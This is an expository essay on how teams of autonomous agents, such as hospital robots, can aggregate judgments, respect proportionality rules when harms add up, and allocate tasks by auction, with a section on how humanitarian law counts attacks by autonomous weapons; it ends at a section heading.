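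Expected harm is also a product of two numbers, the probability of the harm and its severity. Suppose one agent expects a 10% chance that a patient loses one hour of sleep, and another expects a 50% chance that the patient loses five. Their expected losses are 0.1 and 2.5 hours, which average 1.3. Averaging the chances and the hours before multiplying gives 30% of three hours, or 0.9. If the limit is one hour, the robot may go ahead under the second calculation but not the first.

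### The theorem for many-valued judgments

Dietrich and List prove that these failures also affect methods other than averages and medians. Their theorem allows judgments with any number of possible values and applies to *non-simple* problems, in which some minimal forbidden combination covers three or more issues, as the three blocked exits did on the ward. The proportionality rule makes a problem non-simple because the values h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and b = 1 together break it, although an agent could hold any two of them.

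For a non-simple problem, no method meets all six of these conditions:

- *Universality.* The method accepts every list of compliant ballots.
- *Collective rationality.* The method preserves the rule.
- *Anonymity.* All agents count equally.
- *Pairwise neutrality.* Suppose the agents split into two camps, each backing one complete ballot. If a camp wins with its ballot, it would also win if the two camps swapped ballots.
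- *Issuewise independence.* The outcome on each issue depends only on the agents' answers on that issue.
- *Reinforcement monotonicity.* If an agent switches to the ballot that is already the outcome, the outcome stays the same.

Averaging meets the first five of these when the permitted set is convex, so it gives up only reinforcement monotonicity. If five agents estimate a harm at 10 and five at 20, the average is 15. When one of the agents at 10 changes its estimate to 15, the average rises to 15.5. This matters because Dietrich and List also prove that any method that accepts all compliant ballots and violates either issuewise independence or reinforcement monotonicity is open to manipulation, meaning that an agent can sometimes pull the result towards its own view by misreporting that view.

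Suppose three agents estimate the noise of a floor polisher at 40, 50 and 60 units, which gives an average of 50. If the third agent reports 90 instead, the average rises to 60, its true estimate, while the median stays at 50. A broken microphone that reads 90 would shift the average just as much, so this weakness matters even when every agent is honest.

Voting on the reasons has a similar weakness. In the trolley case, agent 2 believes that the sleeper is protected but that the noise is harmless. If it votes against the first claim, that claim loses its majority and the act is permitted. Dietrich and List conclude that in a non-simple problem every method that meets the first four conditions can be manipulated. Whether agents would manipulate the vote depends on how much they know about the other ballots and whether they care about anything besides the outcome.

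One option is to drop universality and rely on the agents disagreeing in an orderly way. List and Pettit describe a condition called *unidimensional alignment*, under which the agents can be arranged in a line so that, on each issue, the yes votes are all on one side and the no votes all on the other. With an odd number of agents, the middle one is in the majority on every issue, so the majority outcome matches that agent's ballot, which complies with the rule. Agents that differ only in caution would form such a line, since the more cautious ones would see more people as protected and more acts as harmful. The trolley agents don't form one, because agent 2 is more worried about the sleeper's status and agent 3 about the noise, and no order of the three puts the yes votes together on one side for both reasons and the verdict. A designer could encourage alignment, for instance by using copies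 of one model with different caution settings, but would still have to check that the ballots line up.

### Choosing one agent's whole ballot

If every ballot obeys a rule, adopting any one of them in full gives an outcome that obeys it too. Endriss calls a method a *generalised dictatorship* if its outcome is always one of the submitted ballots, even if that ballot comes from a different agent each time. These are the only methods that preserve every rule, since an outcome that matches nobody's ballot always breaks some rule that all the ballots obey.

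The term covers some bad methods, such as always obeying robot 1, and some reasonable ones. The *average-voter rule* picks the ballot with the smallest total distance to all the others, where distance is the number of issues on which two ballots differ. The *majority-voter rule* picks the ballot closest to the issue-by-issue majority result. In an example from Endriss with 21 voters and six issues, the two rules pick different ballots.

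| Voters | Ballot | Distance to the majority result | Total distance to all the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 70 |
| 10 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 2 | 53 |
| 10 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 3 | 54 |

No issue has more than ten yes votes, so the majority votes no on every issue. The majority-voter rule then selects the lone voter's ballot because it has the fewest yes votes, although nobody else wants the one project it approves. The average-voter rule selects the ballot of the first group of ten. For a team of robots, the average-voter rule looks like the better default, since an unusual ballot can win under the majority-voter rule just by having few yes votes.

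On the ward, both rules leave one exit clear and fill the other two, as every robot proposed. But the three ballots are equally far from each other and from the majority result, so a tie-break has to decide which exit stays clear. The trolley case also ends in a three-way tie, with one ballot forbidding the act and two permitting it. If the hospital wants restraint, it can break such ties in favour of the ballot that forbids the act.

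Adopting a whole ballot means adopting its mistakes. Suppose nine agents answer twenty questions about a ward, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. On average, a single ballot contains two mistakes, while majority voting on each question produces about 0.02. The average-voter rule tends to pick a better ballot than most, but it can't correct one agent's error with another's answer.

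It also needs all the answers at once. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, defends deciding issues separately, partly because groups often decide them at different times or places. If the robots voted on exit A in the morning and already have a bed there, they would have to move the bed to switch in the afternoon to a ballot that leaves A clear.

### The nearest permitted outcome

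A *distance-based method* searches all the permitted outcomes, including those that no agent proposed, for the one with the smallest total distance to the ballots. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) presents the choice of a most representative voter as the same kind of search, limited to the submitted ballots. Widening the search allows for compromise. With Endriss's 21 voters, "no to everything" has a total distance of 51, lower than any submitted ballot's.

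The wider search protects only the rules the designer has written into it. Suppose at least one of the six projects must go ahead, so "no to everything" is ruled out. The nearest permitted outcomes then approve only one of projects 2 to 6, with a total distance of 52. But every ballot gives projects 2 and 3 the same answer, and does the same for projects 4, 5 and 6. Perhaps project 2 is a boiler and project 3 is its safety valve. All 21 voters respect that connection, but if nobody told the designer about it, the method may approve the boiler without the valve. The average-voter rule would approve both, because it copies the ballot of a voter who knew about the connection.

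Dietrich and List note that distance-based methods meet all their conditions except issuewise independence, as long as the distance is well behaved and ties can be broken. They are therefore open to manipulation too. Distance-based methods suit a hospital that has a complete written rulebook and wants a compromise. Whole-ballot selection is safer when the robots know things the rulebook leaves out.

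### Barring forbidden outcomes before the vote

The hospital could instead remove the forbidden plans before the robots vote. On the ward, it would list the seven plans that leave an exit clear, and the robots would vote for one complete plan. The chosen plan obeys the rule however the robots vote, even if some are faulty or malicious. Preservation doesn't cover those cases, so this guarantee is stronger when the rule is known.

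This method works only if someone can list the plans that the rules bar. Anyone can see whether a plan blocks all three exits, but whether a plan harms a protected party depends on who is protected. Agents can agree on that rule but disagree about who is protected, and therefore about which plans it bars. They must then decide together which plans to bar before they vote, and the trolley dilemma can return in that decision.

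Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this kind of decision, which they call *collective consent*, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Each agent states how much it values every option and which options it finds acceptable. The method returns the options that the group accepts, which may be all or none of them, and somebody later chooses among the accepted options. The simplest method accepts every option that at least a fixed share of the agents approve. Dong and colleagues prove that these threshold methods are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat agents and options equally, and never count an extra approval against an option.

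A majority threshold gives a minority no protection. Suppose ten agents consider twenty plans. Seven think the person asleep on the bench is a staff member, whom the rule doesn't protect, so they approve every plan. The other three think the person is a patient. Every plan still gets at least 70% approval and passes the threshold, including those that would harm the person most.

Dong and colleagues therefore let a minority block options in proportion to its size. Their *disapproval veto core* lets a group of agents block a plan if they all disapprove of it and all prefer enough of the other plans to it. Three agents out of ten must prefer more than 70% of the twenty plans, so they can block the five plans they all rank lowest. Their *approval-weighted veto core* sets this threshold by comparing the number of objectors with the number of agents who approve the plan. Three objectors against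 seven supporters can block the eight plans they all rank lowest, and one objector against nine supporters can block the two it ranks lowest. This second method also guarantees that at least half of the agents approve every accepted plan.

In tests on real and synthetic data, each simpler method failed where the theory predicted. One dataset contained 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt. In 50 of these cases, the majority threshold accepted a response that a minority with proportional veto power could have blocked. In 52, the disapproval veto core accepted a response that fewer than half of the people approved. Another dataset had 60 cases based on a survey about who should receive a donated kidney. The majority threshold failed in the same way in 37 of them, and the disapproval veto core did so in all 60. The approval-weighted version had neither problem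 in any of the five datasets.

These methods divide influence fairly, but a rule against harming patients is meant to hold however many agents recognise the patient. If twelve of the twenty plans would harm the sleeper, the three agents can block only eight of them, and the group might still choose one of the other four. Hervé Moulin showed in the 1980s that a method that always leaves at least one option cannot give a group a veto over more than its proportional share, so stronger vetoes, including the approval-weighted one, can leave no options.

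A hospital could accept that risk and treat a person as protected if any robot thinks so, as long as the robots have a safe default, such as stopping and calling a nurse, for when every plan is ruled out. A single faulty robot could then stop the whole team. Dong and colleagues also assume that agents report honestly, and they leave open how far their methods would discourage lying.

### Settling for "almost always"

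A hospital might tolerate a method that decides each issue separately and breaks the rule only very rarely. The separate-issue methods that never break the trolley rule are known to be the *oligarchies*, apart from methods that fix some answers in advance. In an oligarchy, the group says yes to an issue only if every member of a chosen set of agents does. Oligarchies lean towards permission, because any oligarch who doesn't find the act forbidden can let the trolley through. The opposite method, in which one yes is enough, is more cautious, but it breaks the rule when one agent affirms only that the sleeper is protected and another affirms only that the noise would do harm.

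Majority voting produces contradictory positions in 9% of votes with three agents, 15% with five and 20% with nine, if each agent accepts or rejects each of the two reasons by an independent coin flip. The rate approaches 25% as the group grows.

Nehama proved that, for rules of this kind, a method that fails rarely enough must closely resemble one that never fails. But with ten times as many agents, the failure rate had to be a hundred times lower, which left open the possibility of a new method for large teams. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) ruled this out for the trolley rule when the group uses the same method on every issue. They showed in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* that a method that rarely fails is then close to an oligarchy or to a fixed answer, however many agents there are. Alekseev and Filmus (2025) extended the result to every rule on yes-or-no issues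 in *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates*.

The ward vote is only an apparent exception to this. Majority voting is neither an oligarchy nor a fixed answer, yet it almost never blocks every exit when a large team of robots choose at random among the seven compliant ballots. This is because such a team almost never blocks any exit. Majority voting then gives almost exactly the same results as the fixed answer "block nothing", which is no use to a hospital that needs the storage.

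Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, proves a similar result for sorting objects into categories when no category may be empty. Suppose several agents each propose a way to assign five robots to three wards, with at least one robot in each ward, and then vote separately on where each robot goes. If the result almost always covers all the wards and no robot's assignment is nearly fixed in advance, then the method is close to copying a single agent's proposal, possibly with the names of the wards switched. The only other way to always cover every ward is to permanently assign one robot to each ward and let the agents vote on the remaining two.

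All these results assume that the agents form their opinions independently, and Nehama concedes that his uniform distribution is unrealistic. Agents that mostly agree, or that are good at finding the truth, will break the rule less often. Dietrich and List prove that if independent agents are equally competent on every issue, the chance that the medians contradict each other falls to zero as the group grows, because the group finds the truth on each issue and the truth is consistent.

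But agents that are competent on every issue must be competent on the verdict as well as the reasons. If an agent's errors on the two reasons are independent, it must be right about each more than 71% of the time to recognise a forbidden act more than half the time. When nine agents are each right 60% of the time about each reason, their majority votes contradict each other in 35% of the cases where the act is forbidden, and the rate approaches 100% as more such agents join. Copies of one model may also make the same errors, and then a larger team can agree on a consistent answer that is wrong.

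## When permitted acts add up to excessive harm

Averaging combines several agents' estimates of one delivery, but a hospital's robots make many deliveries a night. Each delivery has its own harm and benefit, and the combined effects fall on the patients. The total harm may be disproportionate even if each delivery is proportionate.

### When proportionality survives addition

Call an act proportionate if its harm h is at most c times its benefit b, where c is the same for every act. If n acts are all proportionate, adding up the inequalities gives

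h₁ + … + hₙ ≤ c(b₁ + … + bₙ).

This protects the patients only if the harms don't compound and the benefits don't overlap. The actual harm must be no greater than the sum of the separate harms, and the actual benefit must be no smaller than the sum of the separate benefits.

Suppose three robots each make a delivery with harm 2 and benefit 3, and c is 1. If they bring infusion pumps to three different patients, the night's total harm is 6 and its total benefit is 9. In the earlier case, where all three pumps go to a patient who needs only one, the total harm is still 6 but the total benefit is 3.

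Harms can also compound. A patient woken once may soon fall asleep again, but one woken three times may lie awake until morning. If three disturbances together cause a harm of 12, that harm outweighs even three separate benefits.

Acts that would be excessive on their own are sometimes justified together. Suppose three robots each carry one part of a dialysis machine, which is useless until all the parts arrive. Each trip does a harm of 2 and, judged alone, brings no benefit, but the three trips together do a harm of 6 for a benefit of 9. If every robot applied the rule only to its own trip, none would set out, and the patient would go without treatment.

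| Three deliveries | Each judged alone (harm, benefit) | All together (harm, benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps for three patients | 2, 3: proportionate | 6, 9: proportionate |
| Three pumps for one patient | 2, 3: proportionate | 6, 3: excessive |
| Pumps for three patients, with compounding harm | 2, 3: proportionate | 12, 9: excessive |
| Three parts of one machine | 2, 0: excessive | 6, 9: proportionate |

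The robots can avoid both excessive totals if they take turns and each counts only the harm and benefit its own delivery would add. Once the first pump has arrived, a second pump for the same patient adds a harm of 2 and no benefit, so the second robot does not deliver it. This works in general because the added harms sum to the total harm, and the added benefits to the total benefit, however the acts interact. But each robot must know what the others have done, and three robots that set out at the same moment may each assume it is first. Unless the robots assess the dialysis machine's three trips as one plan, the method also blocks its delivery, because the first part adds only harm.

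A total can be proportionate even when one of the acts in it is not. A delivery with harm 5 and benefit 3 is excessive, but adding it to one with harm 1 and benefit 10 gives a total harm of 6 and benefit of 13, which is acceptable. The verdict depends on which acts go into the sum. Lawyers also have to choose which acts to count together in the law of war, where the proportionality rule comes from.

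### What the law counts as one attack

The rule is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It is set out mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on attacks to apply the same test beforehand, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to fail it. Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, stresses that the test concerns what a commander could expect before the attack, even if events turn out differently.

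*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the proportionality test applies to "each attack". Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes the test as an absolute ceiling on the incidental civilian harm that an attack may be expected to cause. But the treaty does not settle how many shots make up one attack. Article 49(1) defines attacks only as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses this article as its starting point for testing language models on military decisions.

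At least ten states have declared that "military advantage" in this comparison means the advantage of the attack as a whole, rather than of isolated parts of it: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their statements appear in Verdragenbank's *Aanvullend Protocol bij de Verdragen van Genève van 12 augustus 1949*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. The statute of the International Criminal Court similarly refers to the "overall" advantage, and it makes an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive.

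This reading is reasonable. Suppose an army has to destroy three bridges to cut off an enemy force. Destroying only one achieves nothing, because the enemy can still use the other two. The advantage exists only for the attack as a whole. The bridges are like the parts of the dialysis machine.

But the declarations concern advantage and do not mention harm. Suppose an air force plans to strike three radars, although losing any one of them would blind the enemy's air defence. Each strike does 2 units of harm, and the whole attack brings 3 units of advantage. A planner who compares each strike's harm with the whole attack's advantage will approve all three, causing 6 units of harm for 3 of advantage. Gillard, who writes about the harm side of the test, discusses applying the same yardstick to both sides, which here would mean comparing the total harm from all three strikes with the advantage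 of the whole attack.

### Thirteen attacks or one

Autonomous weapons make it harder to decide what counts as a single attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) describes them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention. Activating one may therefore lead to many strikes, and the user cannot know in advance exactly what, when or where it will strike.

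Kwik (2024), in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, notes that lawyers often require a human commander to make a legal judgment for each attack. Counting every shot as an attack rules out autonomous weapons, because the commander must then judge every shot. If each activation counts as one attack, a single judgment covers whatever the weapon does until it stops.

Between these extremes, Kwik sets out a scale. An attack may be a single *shot*, all the shots at a single *target*, a burst of shots at a small *group* of targets, or all the shots at targets that share a *signature*, meaning a characteristic such as being a tank. The Asser Institute (2024), the research centre where Kwik works, illustrates the scale with a commander who activates a weapon twice. At noon, it fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. At three o'clock, it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes.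 Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, and counting targets gives eight. Kwik's own method, which groups strikes that are close in time and space, gives five. That number fits if the strikes on the platoon count as one attack and the strikes on each of the four guarding tanks count as a separate attack.

Invented figures show how the verdict changes with the unit being judged. Suppose destroying any tank brings an advantage of 3. The platoon is in open country, where destroying each tank does a civilian harm of 1. In the city, destroying each of three tanks does a harm of 2, but the fourth stands beside a block of flats, and the single shot that destroys it does a harm of 8. Five of the other tanks take two shots each. The two shots do equal harm, and the first achieves nothing without the second.

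| What counts as one attack | Number of attacks | Excessive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 | 6 (five first shots, and the shot beside the flats) |
| All shots at one target | 8 | 1 (the tank beside the flats, 8 against 3) |
| Strikes close in time and space | 5 | 1 (the tank beside the flats, 8 against 3) |
| Each activation | 2 | 1 (the whole afternoon, 14 against 12) |
| All shots at tanks that day | 1 | none (18 against 24) |

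The problem does not depend on precise figures like these, which real commanders do not have. Zając quotes the military lawyer Gary Solis as saying that no formula resolves the dilemma. If all the tanks count as one attack, the low harm in open country at noon offsets the high harm beside the flats three hours later. If each shot counts as a separate attack, the rule forbids a first shot whose only purpose is to make the second effective.

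Kwik argues that very narrow and very broad units both conflict with the principles and practice of targeting. The choice of unit also affects how often a commander must verify targets and consider cancelling an attack. According to an article in the legal journal JUSTICE, attacking states generally prefer to assess a whole campaign, because attacks that do little collateral damage can then offset those that do more. The Asser Institute likewise associates narrow units with humanitarian interests and broad ones with military efficiency.

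That is true of the tank beside the flats, but not of the radars. If each radar strike is a separate attack with an advantage of 3, all three pass. Assessing all the radars together as one wider unit rules out the attack, so the wider unit protects civilians better here. Grouping strikes by closeness in time and space might miss this unit, since the radars might be fifty kilometres apart. Closeness is a sensible guide to how much a commander can supervise at once, but acts far apart can still serve the same purpose or harm the same people.

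### Civilian harm over many attacks

A civilian in a long war may live through hundreds of attacks, each of them lawful. A research project described in a grant abstract on the website Trea calls this a blind spot in the law. It proposes a standard of "strategic proportionality", under which the parties would also have to weigh the cumulative civilian harm against clearly defined strategic objectives. A commander would have to pass this test as well as the existing one for each attack, so a state could not excuse an excessive attack by pointing to harmless ones. The existing test catches the tank beside the flats, and the cumulative test could catch a series of strikes that all serve the same purpose.

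Diamond and van Benthem examine how far existing law covers one kind of cumulative harm, the mental harm of living through repeated attacks. They consider the proportionality rule and two broader protections, the general protection of civilians from the dangers of military operations and the duty to take constant care to spare them. They conclude that the parties to a conflict must set up a framework for implementing these protections. The duty of constant care seems a more natural basis than the proportionality rule for counting accumulated harm, because it applies throughout military operations rather than to one attack at a time.

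Giving attackers the benefit of the doubt also becomes harder to defend over many attacks. Zając reports the view that the law permits an attack if its proportionality is in doubt. Suppose a hundred attacks each do 10% too much harm, but commanders can estimate the harm of each only to within about 30%, so no single attack is clearly excessive. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the total harm is uncertain by only about 3%. The campaign as a whole is therefore clearly excessive. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Zając quotes, would reverse the presumption and have soldiers refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate.

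### Small risks from many agents

Other rules limit the probability of harm. Suppose a hospital forbids any robot trip that has more than a 1% chance of injuring someone. Ten robots each make one trip with a 0.5% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance that someone gets hurt is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. Two robots would together stay just under 1%, but three would exceed it. If all ten make such a trip every night for thirty nights, the chance of at least one injury is 78%.

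Whether the robots have broken a rule depends on whose risk the rule limits. If each of the ten endangers a different patient, no patient faces a risk above 0.5%, and the robots stay within a limit of 1% per patient. If all ten pass the same bed, that patient faces a risk of 4.9%, which exceeds the limit. In both cases, the robots exceed a 1% limit on the chance that anyone is injured.

A hospital can limit the team's risk without knowing whether the robots' failures are independent. If one software fault would make all ten robots fail together, the chance that someone is hurt falls to 0.5%, but ten accidents then happen at once. The expected number of accidents is 0.05 either way. However the failures are related, the chance of at least one accident can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5% here. To keep the team's risk at or below 1%, the hospital can therefore limit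 each of the ten robots to 0.1%. If it knew the failures were independent, it could raise this limit only to 0.1005%.

### The two skiers

A 1% limit is meant to keep risk low, whereas an *absolute prohibition*, such as "never kill an innocent person", is meant to hold whatever the benefits of breaking it. Jackson and Smith (2006) argue in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* that such prohibitions cannot handle uncertainty, because small risks add up.

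In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman believes that one ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone who is innocently unaware of the danger. There is a small chance that each skier is innocent, and the two chances are independent. The argument, which Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, and Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, both restate, goes as follows:

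1. Anyone who accepts an absolute prohibition needs to know what to do when an act might violate it.
2. A chance above zero cannot be enough to forbid the act. Almost any act might break some promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would forbid almost everything.
3. The prohibition cannot apply only when a violation is certain, because almost nothing is certain and the prohibition would have no effect.
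4. There must therefore be a threshold, a probability of violation above which the act is forbidden.
5. Two acts can each be below the threshold although the pair is above it. If the threshold is 10% and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, shooting both has a 17% chance of killing at least one innocent person.
6. So the marksman ought to shoot the first skier and ought to shoot the second, but ought not to shoot both.
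7. If someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both.

The last two statements contradict each other. Huemer calls his version of the final premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" and applies the argument to courts. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and a court convicts when the defendant has at most a 1% chance of being innocent. If that chance is 1% in each of a hundred independent cases, there is a 63% chance that the court convicts at least one innocent person, and over a thousand cases it is almost certain to. The court could avoid this by requiring complete certainty, but then it could never convict anyone.

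One way to defend a zero threshold is to narrow the prohibition. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they merely foresee. If only intentional harm to the innocent is absolutely forbidden, a bomber pilot who is unsure whether civilians will die may still be sure of not intending their deaths. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions. Huemer suggests that a rule about conscious intentions might avoid this objection, but he raises a more serious one. The marksman certainly intends to shoot the skiers but is uncertain whether they are innocent.

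Other philosophers do not treat such prohibitions as absolute. Seth Lazar assigns violations a large but finite weight and multiplies that weight by the probability of a violation, so risks add up as they do in a calculation of expected harm. Tarsney objects that this removes most of what distinguished such prohibitions from a weighing of consequences.

Tarsney instead keeps the threshold and gives a reason for it. Suppose someone has a ticket to a match but may have promised to paint a friend's house that afternoon. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any loss of it. If the chance that they promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Below 50%, the match offers the better chance of a thoroughly enjoyable afternoon with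 no broken promise, so this reasoning no longer requires painting. Tarsney concedes that 50% seems far too high for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter rules.

To deal with the two skiers, Tarsney proposes a principle called *Minimalism*, under which the threshold applies to each choice separately. Shooting both skiers is then the result of two permissible choices, and its combined risk is irrelevant. This holds even if the marksman could hit both with a single bullet, because it would still be possible to shoot either one alone. But if the only options are to shoot both or neither, there is just one choice, with a 17% risk, and the marksman must let twenty people die. Whether the marksman may shoot both therefore depends on whether it was possible to shoot only one, which Tarsney accepts as a drawback of the view.

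Minimalism has a serious drawback for a team of robots. If one switch controls all ten of a hospital's robots, turning them on is a single choice with a 4.9% risk, which exceeds the hospital's 1% limit. If each robot has its own switch, Minimalism permits the hospital to turn on all ten, even though the patients are in the same danger. Minimalism removes the contradiction from the marksman's duties, but a designer who wants to limit the number of injuries still has to add up the risks.

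### Harms too small to notice

Agents can also do serious harm together when each one's contribution is too small to notice. Derek Parfit gives the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each used to torment one victim by turning a switch a thousand times, and no single turn made a noticeable difference to the pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

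Noise on a ward can build up in the same way. People can barely detect a difference of one decibel between two sounds. If four identical machines are humming, a fifth raises the level by 0.97 decibels, and each further machine adds less than the one before. Thirty-six machines could therefore join the first four without any one of them breaking a rule against noticeably increasing the noise. Together they would raise the level by ten decibels, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud.

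In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that in cases like Parfit's, if the victims end up in noticeably more pain, some button press must make a difference that a victim could report. Nobody knows which press it will be, so each one has some chance of causing real harm, and its expected harm is not zero. Julia Nefsky replies that there may be no such press, because a vague boundary need not have a sharp point at which the pain gets worse.

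Designers can avoid the problem without settling this dispute by having each robot record its share of the measured total, however small, instead of asking whether anyone would notice the difference. Rounding small harms down to zero would have the same effect as the torturers' excuse. If ten robots each cause 0.4 units of harm and record it as 0, the hospital's records will show no harm when the patients have suffered 4 units.

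### Separate allowances or one shared account

A hospital can limit the total harm by giving each robot its own allowance or by having all the robots share one. Suppose again that three robots may together make no more than ten trips past the beds each night. An allowance of three trips each keeps the total to at most nine, and the robots do not need to communicate. But if robot 1 has six urgent deliveries and the other two have one each, robot 1 must stop after three, although all eight trips would fit within the limit. The allowances also depend on the size of the team, because adding a fourth robot with the same allowance would let the total reach twelve.

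Military planners already use limits of this kind for single strikes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from an American military concept, the non-combatant casualty value. Zając proposes a "price tag" approach, in which commanders decide in advance how much collateral damage they will accept to destroy each type of military equipment. This works best in a war of attrition, where each destroyed tank weakens the enemy a little more, so the benefits roughly add up. It would work badly for the three radars, because the weapon could cause the collateral damage allowed for three targets while gaining only a single advantage.

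With a shared account, robot 1 could make all six of its deliveries. Each robot has to reserve a trip before it sets out, because if robots only checked the balance, two might both see that one trip was left and both go, making eleven trips in total. Reserving trips also makes the limit simple enough for engineers to prove that the whole team obeys it.

The account can also protect proportionality if it records the purpose of each trip. A robot that asks to bring a second pump to the same patient would then find that the trip adds harm but no benefit. Robots carrying parts of one machine could reserve their trips as a single plan. Separate allowances can do neither, and a robot that stays within its allowance can still disturb patients without benefiting anyone.

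The main weakness of a shared account is that the robots need a working connection to it. The hospital could reserve two trips for each robot to use if the connection fails and put the other four in the account, so the total still cannot exceed ten. The hospital must also decide who may draw on the account first. Otherwise, the robots could make nine linen deliveries before midnight and have only one trip left when two patients need pumps at three in the morning, even though the ward has kept to its limit.

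## Auctions and markets that allocate tasks

If a ward allows only ten robot trips a night, assigning them first come, first served can use them up on less important jobs, such as delivering linen. An auction can instead give each trip to the robot that would make the best use of it. Each robot calculates a bid from its own position, battery and schedule, and the highest bidder gets the trip, so the team can divide the work without sending all its information to a central planner.

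*Task Allocation using a Team of Robots* (2022), a survey, describes three common auction formats. A single-item auction sells one task at a time, a multi-item auction sells several in the same round, and a combinatorial auction lets robots bid on groups of tasks. Bids on groups can reflect that two deliveries on the same corridor require less travel together than apart. But twenty tasks form more than a million groups, so few teams could evaluate them all.

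### The bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced a compromise called the *consensus-based bundle algorithm*. Engineers still build on it. For example, *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies it to satellites.

A *bundle* is the list of tasks that a robot currently claims, in the order in which it added them. The robot's bid for a task is the amount by which the task would raise the value of its own plan. The robots repeat two phases until no claim changes:

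1. *Building bundles.* Each robot, working alone, adds the task with the highest bid it can make, then the next highest, until its bundle is full or it can win nothing more. It may add a task only if its bid beats the highest bid it has heard of.
2. *Comparing bids.* The robots tell their neighbours which robot is winning each task and with what bid. Timestamps help them to discard old news. A robot that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks releases that task and every task it added afterwards.

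Suppose three robots can each take up to two of three jobs: parking a bed at exit A, a trolley at exit B and a hoist at exit C. The table gives the value of each job if the robot does it first. A job done second is worth half that value because it has to wait.

| | Bed at A | Trolley at B | Hoist at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Robot 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

In the first round, robot 1 bids 10 for A and 4 for B, robot 2 bids 9 for B and 2 for A, and robot 3 bids 8 for A and 3 for C. Robot 1 wins A and robot 2 wins B. Robot 3 loses A. It also releases C, even though no other robot has bid for it, because it based its bid of 3 on parking the bed first. In the second round, robot 3 bids 6 for C as its first job. No robot can now beat a winning bid, so the auction ends with one job for each robot.

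### What the guarantees cover

The first of the algorithm's two guarantees is that no two robots end up with the same task. This holds even if the robots disagree about the state of the ward, because they only have to agree on the winning bids. It does require that messages can travel between any two robots, either directly or through others.

The second guarantee is that the allocation has at least half the value of the best possible one. It requires *diminishing marginal gain*, which means that adding other tasks to a bundle never makes a task more valuable. The ward example meets this condition because a job loses half its value when another comes before it.

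The figure of one half is easiest to explain when each robot takes only one task. Each award can rule out at most two assignments in the best plan, the one that gave this task to another robot and the one that gave this robot another task. Neither was worth more than the award, because the auction always accepts the highest remaining bid. The best plan is therefore worth at most twice as much as the auction's. The loss can come close to this limit. If robot 1 values task A at 10 and task B at 9, while robot 2 values A at 9 and B at 0, the auction gives A to robot 1 for a total of 10, although the best plan is worth 18.

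Results are usually better than that. In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues (2011) found that simulations typically reached over 90% of the best value. The algorithm does less well at minimizing the team's total travel, for which its guarantee is weaker. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026) measured median scores of 81–84% of the optimum for that goal, compared with about 97% for their own version, in which robots bid on groups of nearby tasks.

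Neither guarantee covers rules about the allocation as a whole. On the ward, the auction met both guarantees. No two robots have the same job, and the total value of 25 is the highest possible because each job went to the robot that values it most. But the robots now occupy all three exits, and the hospital requires at least one to stay clear.

No robot ever claimed more than two exits, so every bundle obeyed that rule at every stage. The best compliant allocation leaves out the hoist and is worth 19. A more accurate auction would not help, because the most valuable allocation is the forbidden one. The high quotas that protect a vote do not carry over to an auction, because a single robot's claim is enough to fill an exit.

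The guarantee against duplicates also depends on a working network. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six allocation methods in a simulator that dropped some of the robots' messages. In tests where the robots had to allocate ten targets among themselves before moving, three methods, including an asynchronous version of the bundle algorithm, no longer reliably reached a workable and stable allocation as communication worsened. Two others remained reliable in every condition. Earlier studies it cites found unassigned and duplicate tasks on unreliable networks, and on a ward a duplicate could mean a second pump for the same patient.

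### Writing the rule into the auction

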